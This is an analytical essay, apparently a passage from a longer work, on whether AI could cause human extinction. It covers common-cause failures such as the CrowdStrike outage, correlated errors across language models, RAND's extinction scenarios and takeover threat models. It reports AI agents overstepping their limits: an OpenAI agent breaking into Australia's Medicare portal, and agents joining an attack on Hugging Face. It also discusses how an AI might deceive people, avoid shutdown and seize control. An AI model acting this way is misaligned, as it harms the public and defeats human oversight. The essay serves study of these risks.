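Suppose a farmer's family eats 1.2 tonnes of grain a year. With fertiliser, he harvests 2 tonnes and has 0.8 tonnes left to sell. Without it, his harvest falls by 35%, to 1.3 tonnes. His family can still eat, but he has only 0.1 tonnes left to sell, almost nine-tenths less than before.

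If most farmers in the region were in his position, the people who buy grain would go hungry long before the people who grow it. The farmer would lose most of his income and the means to buy medicine, tools or seed. A neighbour who grew only cotton would be much worse off, because he would have no food of his own and little to sell for it. Both farmers could also lose the sunlight their crops need, and an epidemic could reach them through the nearest market town.

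The third case is a Pacific island village that grows its own food and fishes. It may be among the few places without even a 3G signal. Jehn and colleagues suggest that some islands, such as those of Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands, could maintain traditional ways of life after a global catastrophe, because they produce plenty of food and rise well above the sea. In 2022 a huge underwater eruption cut the cables that connected Tonga to the world and its islands to one another. A village that feeds itself could lose such a connection without losing its food supply.

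Even so, "self-sufficient" usually means self-sufficient in food. The village may use fuel for its boats, and Jehn and colleagues expect fuel and medicine to be the first imports to run short on islands that cannot make them. A person who needs insulin could die within weeks, and infections that antibiotics now cure would become dangerous again. So e is not quite zero for reach through dependence, though the share of villagers who died would probably be small. The villagers could do least about physical reach. A darkened sky would affect their gardens and fishing, and a disease could arrive with a visitor or a boat.

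These cases would be misleading if we assumed that people stayed where they were. Hungry city dwellers would move towards food, and they might take the farmer's stored food or bring disease to his village. The islanders are better protected, since few people could reach them without fuel.

### Reach and killing

Sceptics can accept everything above and still deny that it makes AI a lethal threat. More than a billion people use AI, and no deployed system has killed a large share of any population or shown that it could. Software cannot starve anyone by itself. Each step from a failed program to a death gives people a chance to intervene, by running the grid by hand, rationing fuel or sending food. Most technical failures are also temporary, and people can endure a lot for a few days.

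When software controls physical systems that people depend on, its failure can endanger many who have never used it. A cyberattack on a hospital's power supply, for example, could kill a patient on a ventilator. The more an economy relies on digital control, the more deaths a purely digital event could cause.

The evidence for this reply gets weaker with each step. The first step is well supported, because attackers have already disrupted a national grid through its software, although those attackers were human and the operators recovered. The next step, from a long loss of power to a shortage of food, follows from how modern farming and transport work and from models of crop yields. The size of the effect is uncertain, because no continent has been without power for months in modern times. Jehn and colleagues treat a globally coordinated cyberattack on this scale as hypothetical. The last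 step, from shortage to mass death, depends largely on how people respond. Cuba got through the loss of much of its usual fuel and fertiliser, but it was a single country and the rest of the world was still functioning.

As a crude upper estimate of the deaths that dependence alone could cause, suppose an infrastructure collapse killed everyone in urban areas and nobody else. That would kill about two-thirds of humanity, far more than any disaster in history, and leave about 2.6 billion people alive. Nobody has shown that a blackout could kill on that scale, and some city dwellers would surely find food. But many rural people depend on bought food, fertiliser or medicine, and they would die too. Extinction through dependence alone is implausible because the people who depend least on modern systems would have to die from losing systems they hardly use. An AI meant to kill everyone would have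 to reach those people physically.

For the large majority who do depend on these systems, the most important unknown is how long a failure would last. Losing card payments for a week is an inconvenience, but going two seasons without fertiliser can cause a famine. An AI that kept attacking could prolong an outage by undoing repairs, whereas after an accident engineers would have time to make the repairs and would need to make them only once.

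It is also unknown whether anyone would be left to help. The 1815 eruption of the Tambora volcano in Indonesia cooled the climate, and Europe's harvests failed. Jehn and colleagues credit imports from Russia with averting famine in Europe. Those imports were possible only because Russia still had grain to sell and could deliver it.

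## Whether many AI systems would fail together, and how much warning there would be

The argument about AI assumes that harm would come everywhere at once, leaving no region to help the others. This would require many systems to fail or turn harmful at about the same time, before people in the places hit last could learn from the places hit first.

### Ten regions and one shared cause

Suppose the world has ten regions, and in each one the systems people depend on have a 10% chance of breaking down in a given decade. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that all ten regions have one in the same decade is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

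A common-cause failure is the failure of several systems at once because they share a component, supplier or flaw. Suppose each of ten regions has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten regions fail together is one in ten billion. Now suppose a tenth of each region's risk comes from a single cause that makes all ten fail whenever it occurs, such as a fault in software they all use. That cause has a 1% chance of occurring, so the chance that all ten fail together is at least 1%. This is a hundred million times higher than if the failures were independent, although no single region is more likely to fail than before.

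In symbols, if each region fails with probability p, and a share β of that risk comes from the shared cause,

P(all fail) ≥ β × p.

The number of regions does not appear in this formula. With twenty regions, the chance of total failure would be one in a hundred billion billion if they failed independently, but at least 1% with the shared cause. Adding refuges, or better protecting each one against local dangers, therefore does not reduce the risk from a danger they all share.

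A shared cause is also hard to detect from past failures. An average of one region fails per decade whether the regions are independent or share a cause. The chance of a decade with no failures is 35% if they are independent and 38% if they share a cause, so the more dangerous case would usually look slightly safer.

The 1% assumes that the shared cause hits every region without exception. If it hit each region with a probability of 90%, it would take down all ten in only 35% of the cases in which it occurred. At 50%, it would do so about once in a thousand. The chance of total failure therefore depends heavily on whether a shared cause reaches nearly everyone or merely a great many people. (None of these figures is a chance of extinction, because people can survive in a region whose systems have failed.)

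### One faulty file

On 19 July 2024 a single faulty file from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, crashed computers around the world. CrowdStrike's Falcon software protects the computers of large organisations, and the company regularly sends it small files that help it recognise new kinds of attack. When Falcon loaded the faulty file, it tried to read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed.

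CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file affected about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), or more than 100,000 a minute on average. ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina, received its first reports of crashed computers three minutes after the withdrawal. About 60% of the group's 14,500 devices crashed that day, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025).

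The CrowdStrike outage grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and disrupted banks, hospitals and shops, according to Fortune's *CrowdStrike blames ‘undetected error’ for outage that grounded thousands of flights* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) also lists government agencies and public safety systems among those affected.

CrowdStrike already had a procedure that could have contained the damage. New versions of Falcon go first to the company's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The small files skipped these stages because they are meant to counter new attacks quickly. A program checked each file before release, but a bug in the program let the faulty one through. The company also trusted the process because four earlier files of the same kind had caused no trouble.

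Most computers were unaffected. The 8.5 million that crashed were less than 1% of Windows machines. Mac and Linux computers did not crash, nor did machines that were off or offline during the 78 minutes. China was almost entirely unaffected, because few organisations there used CrowdStrike. The Straits Times' *Tech outage leaves China unscathed showcasing drive for selfsufficiency* reports that essential services ran normally, and an analyst quoted in NBC Chicago's *Here’s why China was largely unaffected by Friday’s IT outage* (2024) said only some foreign companies there had problems.

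Recovery took from minutes to more than a week. Many machines worked again after a restart, but on others a technician had to delete the file by hand, and ECU Health's staff had to repair 729 devices in person. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, found signs of disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Of the disrupted services, 58% were back within six hours, but 8% were out for more than 48 hours. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of the Windows machines running its software were online again by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. The remaining gap was within normal variation.

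So one mistake can reach much of the world at once. This one disrupted work in dozens of countries in little over an hour, far faster than any epidemic could spread. But the fault reached only CrowdStrike's customers. The effects were still broad because, as Microsoft points out, those customers include many companies that run critical services. In terms of the ten regions, the fault hit part of most regions but no region entirely.

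Tully and colleagues found that the outage also disrupted 239 services directly related to patient care, including fetal monitors and systems for viewing scans. They could not tell whether anyone was harmed, because they measured only which hospital systems responded over the internet.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A faulty update to an AI model used on every continent could cause a failure like CrowdStrike's. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes the danger that one widely used model fails from the danger that several models fail together. If hospitals in one country use one company's model and hospitals in another use a rival's, a fault in one model should leave the other country's hospitals working, unless both models have the same fault.

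*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share errors. On a leaderboard run by Stanford University, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they were choosing at random among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

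Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since one wrong answer may be much more tempting than the others. The gap between 60% and the third expected from random choice therefore overstates how much the models have in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead compares the agreement between two models with the agreement expected by chance, given how tempting each wrong answer is.

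Another measure is the correlation between models' errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If n models' errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Three studies from 2026 provide values of ρ. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three well-known models on 568 questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. It compared frontier models, the most capable available, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

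| Who makes the errors | Error correlation | Number of independent sources they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Small models making estimates | 0.59 | 30 count as 1.65 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini making forecasts | 0.77 | 3 count as 1.2 |
| People making forecasts | 0.1–0.3 | 3 count as 1.9–2.5 |
| Frontier models judging answers | 0.44 | 6 count as 1.9 |
| One frontier and one open-weight model judging answers | 0.07 | 2 count as 1.9 |

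However many models one adds, the number of independent sources never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 1.7 for the small models.

The studies disagree about what makes models err alike. In Kim and colleagues' data, models agreed more often if they shared a developer or a base model. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points and a shared base about 8. Accuracy also mattered, and on the Stanford leaderboard it mattered much more. By their regression, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 points more often than two average models, while a shared developer added only 2 points.

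Several later studies found that sharing a developer made little or no difference to how similar models' errors were. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the error correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a second checker shared just as many errors with the first when it came from a different model family. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in a simulated financial market, two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weaker models from the same company.

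*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives some plausible reasons why AI systems might fail together. Developers train them on overlapping data, such as the web archive Common Crawl, and use similar designs and training methods. How much each of these contributes is unclear, and the experiment with frontier judges could not identify the cause.

Even strongly correlated models seldom all fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. But all 15 were wrong on only 1.6% of questions. That is still far more often than if their errors were independent, in which case 15 models that each missed 30% of questions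 would all miss the same one about once in 70 million questions.

Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market shows the same effect. Up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of people (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been poor candidates, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

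Errors on exam questions are weak evidence about catastrophes. A shared flaw causes simultaneous failures only if something triggers it everywhere at once. CrowdStrike's file did this because it went to every customer at the same time. But if a flaw appears only when someone asks an unusual question, the failures will be scattered over months, and engineers could repair the model after the first few. False information can trigger a shared flaw if many systems receive it together. In the simulated market, misleading information made the market's errors five to seven times as large as they were without language models, because the models went wrong together.

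AI systems might also act together deliberately, though perhaps not all of them would. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that had found one another joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Checkpoints and pauses

Even if AI systems could fail together, people might see the danger coming and stop it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this view as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. It concerns superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking. Before such an AI could destroy humanity, people would have to:

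- build it;
- give up control of the resources it needs;
- develop a fully automated economy;
- give it access to weapons of mass destruction;
- fail to shut it down when it became a threat.

Some argue that each of these gives people a chance to prevent the catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would at first need people to supply its energy and chips, so it would have reason to preserve them. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since called AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.

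Swoboda and colleagues doubt that intervention would work once a superintelligence existed. It might earn money on financial markets, break into weapons systems and keep copies of itself in many places. Turning it off could also do great damage if power grids and banks had come to depend on it. They are more hopeful about preventing it from being built, but that requires people to recognise the danger in time and every developer to hold back. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, and competing companies have reason to play down the risks. When the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

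Their reply about the later checkpoints depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. If an AI outwits people at almost everything, it will presumably outwit them when they try to shut it down. The reply applies much less to an AI that is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, which people might still be able to stop. But the checkpoints argument has a gap too, because people might not notice an opportunity to intervene, or might not use it.

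AI companies have been more willing to pause since 2023. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reports that it stopped some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a new model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

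These decisions show that competition does not always prevent a company from stopping. But the companies acted voluntarily, and after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

Releasing a system in stages gives its developer chances to catch faults before it reaches everyone. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the machines it eventually hit, the crashes would have been obvious almost at once, and about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since promised to send such files to a small group first. AI companies also release systems in stages. OpenAI began offering its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and said paying users would get it over the following days. A few days is long enough to catch a fault that crashes computers, but it may not be long enough to catch one that leaves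 them running.

### Eighty-three days in Australia

In June 2026 OpenAI asked one of its agents to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, on 18 June US time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

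| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
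| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI discovered the breach only when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs. Its email alerting Services Australia went to an inbox for public tip-offs, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at the agency dealt with it. The agent had read program files and settings and created a small test file on the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's delay and said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

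A staged release would not have prevented this, because the agent reached a foreign government's server while the public had no access to it. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A check at release comes too late for a system that can already use the internet during training or testing.

The amount of warning people get can be written as

usable warning = time from first sign to harm − time to notice the sign − time to respond.

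If a breach like this had led to serious harm after 60 days, OpenAI would have had about six days to respond, and Services Australia would have learned of the breach more than three weeks after the harm. A law requiring companies to report quickly could remove most of the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the breach and its email. Shortening the 54 days before that record would have required better monitoring. According to The Decoder, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

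The breach went unnoticed for 83 days because it did so little damage. People would notice a national blackout much sooner, but by then it would be too late for a warning. Someone would have to detect the preparations, and an attacker preparing a blackout might also enter a system quietly and leave everything running. There is no indication that the agent in Australia was preparing an attack like this. OpenAI says its models were trying to look up answers.

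One incident cannot show how long detection usually takes. An average over all known incidents would understate that time, because it would leave out the ones nobody has found.

### What it would cost to restore independence

People can make systems less likely to fail together by using different models, keeping networks separate and preserving ways to work by hand, though each of these measures has drawbacks.

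Buying models from several companies may achieve little, since their best models tend to make similar mistakes. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) cites a mathematical argument by Nagaraj and Lee that investors cannot diversify away the risk from shared foundation models, the large general models on which companies build their products. In the results for judges, a frontier model and an open-weight one shared few errors, which suggests that combining different kinds of models may work better. In the fact-checking experiment, replacing a model with a two-stage system gained 10 points when their errors were least alike and 3 when they were most alike, but that comparison covers just six set-ups.

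Using such a mixture often means accepting a weaker second model, and someone has to decide what to do when the two disagree. The loss of accuracy may be small, however. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, frontier models were clearly more accurate in one test but had almost no advantage in another.

A single shared system can also be better for some purposes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against condemning shared systems merely by analogy with planting a single crop, which raises the risk of total crop failure. They doubt, for example, that sharing a system makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere. But they are writing about decisions such as hiring and lending. The comparison with crops fits power and water better, because total failure is the main worry there.

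China's escape in 2024 shows that separate suppliers can protect an entire country from a fault elsewhere. But China may not be safer overall, because a fault in the security software its organisations share could still disable many of them together. Isolation from updates also carries a risk, because an organisation that waits a week for others to test an update is exposed during that week to attacks the update would have stopped.

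Fallbacks can be fairly simple. ECU Health had given its clinical staff mobile phones a few months before the outage, and many of these still worked, so nurses could give medication even when nearby computers were down. Its patient records system also stayed up, partly because the file happened to arrive around midnight, when many of the servers that run the system were not in use. Other hospitals may cope less well. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work by hand, and that doing so is associated with more medical errors. A fallback needs equipment and regular practice, which will seem like a waste of money in most years.

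A fallback can still greatly reduce the chance of total failure, even if few places have one. In the earlier example, a shared cause had a 1% chance of hitting all ten regions. If one region had a fallback that worked nine times out of ten, the chance of all ten being disabled would fall to 0.1%. If three regions had fallbacks that each worked four times out of five, it would fall to 0.008%, or one in 12,500. That last figure assumes that the fallbacks fail independently. If all three ran on diesel from the same refinery and always failed together, the chance would be 0.2%. The fallbacks also would not help people in the other seven regions unless supplies could reach them.

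Such measures work best against accidents, because a faulty file cannot look for another way in. A capable AI that attacked deliberately could find a different weakness in each system, and the attacker would then be the shared cause of the failures. The agent in Australia did something similar on a small scale when it failed at one agency and then tried another. Different systems would still take an attacker longer to break into, and only someone or something physically present could move a hand-operated valve with no network connection.

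## Whether people in remote places would survive a hostile AI

A long failure of power, payments and supplies could kill a great many people, but most of those who hardly depend on them would survive. Premise 4 of the argument about AI is that isolation, uneven susceptibility and slow spread would not limit the harm an AI does. For that to be true, an AI trying to kill everyone would also have to reach herders in the Sahara, villagers in the highlands of New Guinea and islanders whom no ship visits.

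Many forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought this close to impossible. A team at RAND, an American research organisation, tested the idea scenario by scenario in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025.

### How few survivors would be enough

The tournament had 169 forecasters, 80 of them superforecasters. The median estimate for extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Extinction here meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive.

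More than 99.99994% of the 8.3 billion people alive today would have to die to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. Michael Vermeer, who wrote the RAND study with his colleagues Lathrop and Moon, notes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

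Whether 800,000 people could do that depends on where they are. Suppose the disease reached everyone and spared one person in 10,000 at random. A city of ten million would have about a thousand survivors, and a town of 20,000 would have about two. A village of 500 would have a 95% chance of no survivors. Many survivors would be alone or with a few strangers in a nearly empty city.

Now suppose the disease killed everyone it reached but never got to 800,000 people in remote places. They would still have their families, fields and boats. The death fraction is the same as in the first case, but here people survive because e, rather than f, is slightly below 1. Remoteness protects people in this second way, which is much better for rebuilding a population.

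The forecasters had this second kind in mind. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that about ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples, who have no regular dealings with the outside world. Even if everyone outside the Sahara died, an AI would have to kill more than 99.75% of the people there to leave fewer than 5,000. Another team thought that humanity would survive the worst possible biological attack if even one tribe isolated itself completely.

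These examples are weaker than they look. Many people in the Sahara live in towns that depend on food brought by lorry and pumped water, so a failure of supplies would hurt them too. Uncontacted peoples feed themselves, but they lack immunity to common diseases, and contact could cause deadly epidemics, as it did in the Americas. Together they number ten thousand, only twice the tournament's extinction threshold. If only one tribe survived, it would usually be far below that threshold, and humanity would count as extinct under the tournament's question.

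### Three scenarios

The RAND team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A collapse of civilisation that left survivors did not count as extinction.

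The table gives their conclusions, some taken from passages of the study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

| Scenario | How far dispersal protects people | The team's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Well, because many people live far from any target | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Only where communities isolate themselves in time and nothing comes after them | Could not rule out extinction |
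| Deliberately altered climate | Not at all, once no region is habitable | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer and his colleagues think that even if an AI could launch them all, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and scattered. Some farmland would remain usable, and the sky would darken less than it did after the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

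The team was less confident about disease. Communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, as American Samoa did in 1918, and the team regards reaching them as the main obstacle for an AI. The team could not determine whether an AI was likely to succeed.

People would survive ordinary climate change because they could adapt, moving as far as the poles if they had to. Deliberate, much more extreme warming could leave them nowhere to go. The team acknowledges that this scenario could refute their hypothesis.

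Vermeer's summary for general readers is that killing everyone would be very hard, though not impossible. That is a fair reading, but the original hypothesis held up fully only in the nuclear scenario. Dispersal protects people from weapons that destroy one place at a time, because there are more inhabited places than weapons. A change in the global climate would reach all of those places, so dispersal does not help against it, just as adding regions did not help against a fault in software they all used.

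The team also considered combined dangers. If an AI used several methods, no single method would have to reach everyone. A small surviving population would also be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. For example, five thousand people on one island might count as survivors in a forecasting tournament, but a cyclone could later kill them.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, objected that the team had given no reason why a future AI would use only these three methods. This is a good objection to any claim that AI could never cause extinction. It is a weaker argument that extinction is likely, because nobody can check how well dispersal would protect people from a method nobody has described. The weight one gives to unknown methods depends mostly on how far one expects an AI to surpass human inventors, and a study of known dangers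 cannot settle that.

### What the AI would need

Vermeer and his colleagues found four things that an AI would need in all three scenarios:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

They concluded that an AI without all four would fail, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

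Counting the four conditions is little help in estimating the risk unless one also knows how closely they are related. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a one-in-ten chance. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000. But the last three are abilities, and an AI skilled enough to have one of them might well have the others. If those three always came together, the chance of all four would be one in 100.

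The conditions also describe an AI that starts from a weak position. It has to hide because people could still stop it, and it has to persuade them because it cannot yet do everything itself. An AI that already controlled governments and armies would have much less need to do either. Critics of the RAND study therefore think it starts too early, before the loss of control that would make the rest easier.

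### Would an AI bother to look for them?

Several teams in the tournament argued that an AI would have no reason to hunt people in remote places. One team compared these people to raccoons, which humans could probably exterminate but don't, because raccoons pose little threat. Even an AI that wanted to turn everything into some useless product would gain almost nothing by searching every small island for people.

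The argument is about motive, so it would hold even if the AI could find everyone in remote places. The reply starts with the AI's ability to find them. Unlike the influenza that Poyer and the Samoan chiefs kept out, which could not search for an unguarded beach, an agent with a goal can look for signs of people and return to the places it missed.

Searching does get harder as it goes on. Suppose there are 1,000 hidden communities and each complete search finds half of those that remain. The first search would find 500 communities, while the tenth would take the same effort to find about one and would leave about one hidden. An AI with other uses for its resources might stop long before then, which supports the forecasters. But an AI that controlled most of the world's industry might need only a small share of it for even the tenth search, so the difficulty of searching would protect people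 only from a fairly weak attacker or an indifferent one.

The survivors might not stay harmless either. The forecasters argue that remote people would pose no threat, but *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* adds the condition that they must not start rebuilding civilisation. A few hundred people who fish and grow taro could perhaps live undisturbed for generations. If their descendants built power stations and computers, they would be easier to find and more worth attacking. Researchers who study refuges hope that survivors could restart an industrial society, but with a hostile AI still around, the attempt might get them killed.

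Raccoons are also a favourable example, since they do well in cities and eat what people throw away. Many other species have disappeared, though nobody wanted them dead, because people cut down the forest they lived in.

### Losing the land without being hunted

An AI could make the world uninhabitable as a side effect of its growth. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* compares a superintelligence in control of the world to a technological civilisation, which is not limited by a blast radius as a bomb is, or by antibodies as a disease is. The AI might cover the land with factories and power plants, or heat the planet with the energy they give off.

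People use about 20 terawatts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose an industry started at 20 terawatts and kept doubling its energy use, with power from sources other than the sunlight the Earth already absorbs.

1. After six doublings, it would give off about 1,300 terawatts, or 1% of the absorbed sunlight. That would warm the planet by something like 1–2°C once the climate had adjusted.
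2. After between twelve and thirteen doublings, it would give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun. The planet would have to shed twice as much heat as now, which would make it roughly 50°C hotter.

This would take almost three centuries at 3% growth a year, but less than thirteen years with annual doubling. Long before it was complete, people in the Sahara and on the Pacific islands would be dying with everyone else, even if the AI had no interest in them.

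This reply disputes the first of RAND's four conditions, that the AI must have extinction as an objective. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Vermeer and his colleagues studied attacks that an AI might carry out while people could still resist, and it is hard to see how those could cause extinction by accident. Habitat loss is a danger only after an AI has won and has had years to build unopposed.

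Survival also depends on where the AI builds. One team in the tournament asked why an AI would confine itself to the Earth when there are far more resources elsewhere, in places where machines might have an advantage over people. The Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that could work throughout the solar system would give up very little by leaving our share alone. But its first factories would be on the Earth, and a long detour to spare the inhabitants would still be a drawback for an AI that cared nothing for them.

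An AI that cared slightly about people might spare them even at some loss to itself. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* lists this, perhaps as part of a deal, among the ways humanity could survive. People could also survive if nobody built a superintelligence, if the one they built had goals that matched human values or stayed under human control, or if something stopped its takeover partway through. None of these depends on remoteness, although dispersed survivors might still be alive to benefit if a takeover failed partway.

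### No deadline

People in a refuge need only wait for an epidemic to end, but they would not know how long to hold out against an AI that had taken lasting control. The Existential Risk Observatory argues that such an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

Suppose N isolated communities each have a probability h of being destroyed in any given year. After T years, the expected number left is

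N × (1 − h)ᵀ.

Even a risk that seems tolerable for one lifetime would kill everybody if it continued for long enough. If each of 1,000 remote communities had a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, about 366 would remain after a century and seven after 500 years. After 1,000 years the expected number is 0.04, so there would probably be none.

If the yearly risk instead started at 1% and halved every year, the risks would add up to only 2%, and about 980 of the 1,000 communities would survive indefinitely. Most epidemics are closer to this case. Whether the risk from an AI would also fade depends on whether it kept trying to kill people. The forecasters' point about motive matters here too, since an AI that had lost interest in people might pose almost no risk.

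The formula also ignores births. Human populations can grow by 2% a year in good conditions. If growing communities split to form new ones faster than the AI destroyed existing ones, the number of communities would rise. This would require land and some freedom to move, and the AI would be more likely to notice a growing population.

In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070, so their forecasts allow for the extra time. The median superforecaster gave 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The experts' median rose only from 6% to 7%, so they apparently expected most of the danger to come before 2100.

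### An AI that still needs people

An AI that killed the people who maintain its power stations and data centres might soon stop working, and people who had isolated themselves would then outlive it. The Sociable reports that in the RAND team's pathogen scenario, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

One of the best arguments for survival is that an AI unable to maintain itself would have only a limited time to find the last survivors, who would be the people hardest to find. Vermeer and his colleagues think that full extinction would require follow-up actions even after society had begun to collapse, and a failing AI could not complete them.

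The protection would end if machines could do the work, and the team's study names generally capable robots as an alternative to human help. Another RAND publication, on robotics, warns policymakers that a software update could one day make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. Robots that can deliver parcels or weld car doors are still far from able to keep a chip factory running, and that factory depends on thousands of suppliers, but an AI could wait until robots were good enough.

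A hostile AI could also keep some people alive to work for it, whether under threat, for pay, or without knowing whom they worked for. Its dependence on human work would then protect electricians, miners and chip engineers, along with the farmers who fed them, but not an islander whose work it did not need. Remoteness and usefulness would therefore mostly protect different people. To kill everyone and keep operating, the AI would have to reach people in remote places and do without its human workers.

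*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes it as conceivable that AI systems could lead to human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence. If such a system destroyed itself along with its maintainers, that would be little help to people in cities, but the argument from dispersal would fully apply, because a system too limited to foresee its own shutdown would probably also be too limited to find every village.

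### Rotterdam, 1940

On 14 May 1940 German aircraft bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people. The Dutch army surrendered after Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht too. The Existential Risk Observatory uses the case to argue that RAND measured the wrong thing. The bombing killed about one in 8,000 of the country's roughly 9 million inhabitants, and the rest came under German control. Conquerors seldom kill all their opponents, because they need only make further resistance look pointless.

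Besides those killed in the bombing, more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in five days of fighting, and the German army was already deep inside the country. Even so, the deaths totalled less than 0.05% of the population. If an AI could take control of humanity by killing a similar share, about four million people would die, and some 8.3 billion would be alive when they lost control.

The later years of the occupation support the critics' claim that an attacker that gains control can go on to kill. The Germans murdered more than 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands, many times the number killed in the bombing. They could do this because they controlled the police, the population registers and the railways. An attacker that has won no longer has to overcome resistance everywhere at once and can choose whom to kill and when.

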